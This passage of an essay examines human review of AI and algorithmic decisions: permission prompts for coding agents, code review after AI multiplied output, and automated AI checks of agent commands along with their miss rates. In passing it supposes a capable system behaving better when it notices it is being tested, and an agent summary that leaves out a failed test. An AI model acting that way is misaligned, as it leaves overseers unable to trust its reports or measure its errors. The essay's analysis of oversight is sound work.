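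Users seem to have reached a similar conclusion about routine requests. Almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. If an organization requires approval for every step, people may therefore switch the requests off and stop reviewing the steps.

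People behaved quite differently when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. This isn't a catch rate either, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad, and a user may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else. That possibility is a good reason to ask them, since the user is the authority on what they want, however capable the agent is. A user asked to approve one command out of 80 has to notice a technical danger instead. Virginia's judges, who showed young defendants mercy, were similarly well placed to make that decision.

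### Code review when output doubled

Many software companies require a colleague to look at each proposed code change before it goes into the product. This is close to mandated human review, and AI has recently multiplied the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year.

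The company met its target. By the end, it attributed about 90 percent of the changes to AI. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The rough figures below assume that the earlier percentages held in early 2025.

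| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, both with and without comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. About nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review.

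Reviewers kept pace only in the sense that no permanent backlog formed, largely because the company let changes bypass them. He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add because the change was good.

The available measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that human review had never caught many serious errors, so losing some of it did little harm. Another is that the software reviewers caught the errors instead. The damage may also not have shown yet, since these measures, as He and colleagues point out, miss many defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

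When people did review AI-written changes, they don't seem to have approved them without scrutiny. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to acceptance, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues read this as more engagement by reviewers, though the company chose which changes to label as AI-written, so the labeled changes may not be typical.

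This was a single company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code for AI research and development, where the pattern is less uniform. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no trace of AI, both before and after agents arrived. The typical rate for changes with traces of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally so that the most prolific didn't dominate. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30 percent. It had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, so these people were getting less review even before they had agents. Human review seems to decline mainly when one person produces more than their colleagues can read, rather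 than whenever someone uses AI.

### Where the comparison with state decisions holds

In both settings, human review gets worse as the number of cases grows. No approval rule could have kept Australia's officers checking every Robodebt case. An agency that buys an AI system to handle ten times as many cases, but keeps the same staff to approve them, should expect the same problem. Unless it decides in advance which cases people will examine properly, its staff will have to decide case by case under pressure.

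Reviewers in both settings also tend to rely on the machine's own account. Someone approving an agent's work often reads the agent's summary of it. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the reviewer is like a Durham officer who had only the risk band and the records behind it. Independent evidence is as useful here as it was to the hotline staff in Allegheny County. A reviewer can often get it, for example by running the tests again or opening a file that the summary lists as changed.

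Blame works in a similar way. Permission requests require programmers to make what Anthropic calls "dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day". If one of those decisions goes wrong, the record shows that the programmer approved it, so they can be blamed, just as Detroit's police chief could blame a detective. An official may prefer to follow a system with an excellent record because nobody will blame them for agreeing with it. This may be why Kentucky's judges followed lenient recommendations.

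### Where it breaks down

With more capable AI, the reviewer may not know what would count as a mistake. A detective who doubts a face match can find out where the person was, and a judge understands what a missed court date is. But suppose a system proposes a new way of allocating a city's ambulances, based on patterns in millions of calls. A manager can check whether the plan breaks the law or leaves a district with no cover, but may be unable to tell whether it will save more lives than the old one. The manager can still test it in half of the city and compare deaths, which doesn't require understanding the system's reasoning. When a decision can't be tried out first, human approval perhaps adds some legitimacy, but it gives little protection from error.

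COMPAS gives the same score for the same answers whether or not a researcher is watching, but a more capable system might notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. An agency would then underestimate the system's error rate and could wrongly conclude that it no longer needs human review. Planting errors among real cases partly avoids this problem because it tests the reviewer rather than the system. But testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a system that outperforms them may make other kinds.

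**Copies of one AI model share its errors.** When one of the 62 bail judges overreacted to a violent case, the other judges' defendants were unaffected. If every court in a country used copies of the same model, a quirk in it would affect similar defendants in all of them at once. Michigan's practice of averaging wages had a similar effect, producing thousands of false fraud findings that investigators upheld, so the problem isn't entirely new. But copies of one model may now do many different jobs, including checking each other.

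An advantage of shared errors is that someone has to find them only once. After Michigan's agency learned that averaging was wrong, it could look for the same mistake in all its fraud findings, whereas nobody could correct the idiosyncrasies of 62 judges that way. But as in Allegheny County, having someone approve each case doesn't ensure that anyone looks for a common cause.

The officers and judges in the field studies mostly had to check a machine's output by eye and against whatever records they had. A reviewer today can first ask another AI system to look for mistakes. This could change the results more than any of Detroit's reforms.

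### Should AI check AI?

The best argument for AI-assisted review is that people did poorly without it. When Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers, the check blocked 89 percent of them, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. The check's performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, instead of asking the user each time.

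There is also some evidence from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved each step, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

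Anthropic's article gives no false rejection rate for the automated check. Without one, the catch rate is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100 percent. Users would presumably switch off a check that interrupted them too often, and one customer reports that it blocks something in only about 10 percent of sessions. That suggests the false rejection rate is tolerable but doesn't give a figure to put into the condition.

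The results also show that a person adds little to a good automated check. Testers and software together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the software alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the software also caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Whatever led the software to miss a command apparently also made the command look harmless to the testers, much as a close lookalike can fool two officers in a row.

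A more serious objection is that an AI reviewer may make the same errors as the AI author. If both are versions of the same model, or learned from much the same data, the reviewer may accept the author's mistaken assumptions. Anthropic's test doesn't settle this, because people wrote its dangerous commands to be clearly dangerous. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 12 percent of artificial attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it, but those attacks weren't natural mistakes by the agent either. The diagnosis groups suggest that a second opinion is useful when the reviewer's errors differ from the author's, so an agency would do better to use a different company's model, or a person with different information, than a second copy of the same model.

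AI help doesn't necessarily relieve people who have too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of programmers with follow-up interviews, finds no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the problem. Teams with more changes to review may simply be more likely to adopt it, which would hide some of the benefit. One interviewee described a good way to use AI comments, which is to go to the code they refer to and draw a conclusion from the code itself. Child protection workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills benefited similarly when a score led them to scrutinize other information more effectively.

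The most promising arrangement may be to have software screen everything and send a small number of cases to a person. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. An automated check catches 89 of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones (an invented figure), or 999. A person then reviews 1,088 commands instead of 100,000, and one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. For most of their rejections to be correct, their catch rate has to be only about 11 times their false rejection rate, instead of 999 times. They may also find it easier to stay alert.

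The same arrangement could also undo the software's correct decisions if the person can release commands the check has blocked. Someone as careless as the testers would approve 77 of the 89 dangerous commands. People would probably take more care over a command that comes with a warning, but Anthropic's figures don't show how much more. Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who wants to go ahead with one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.
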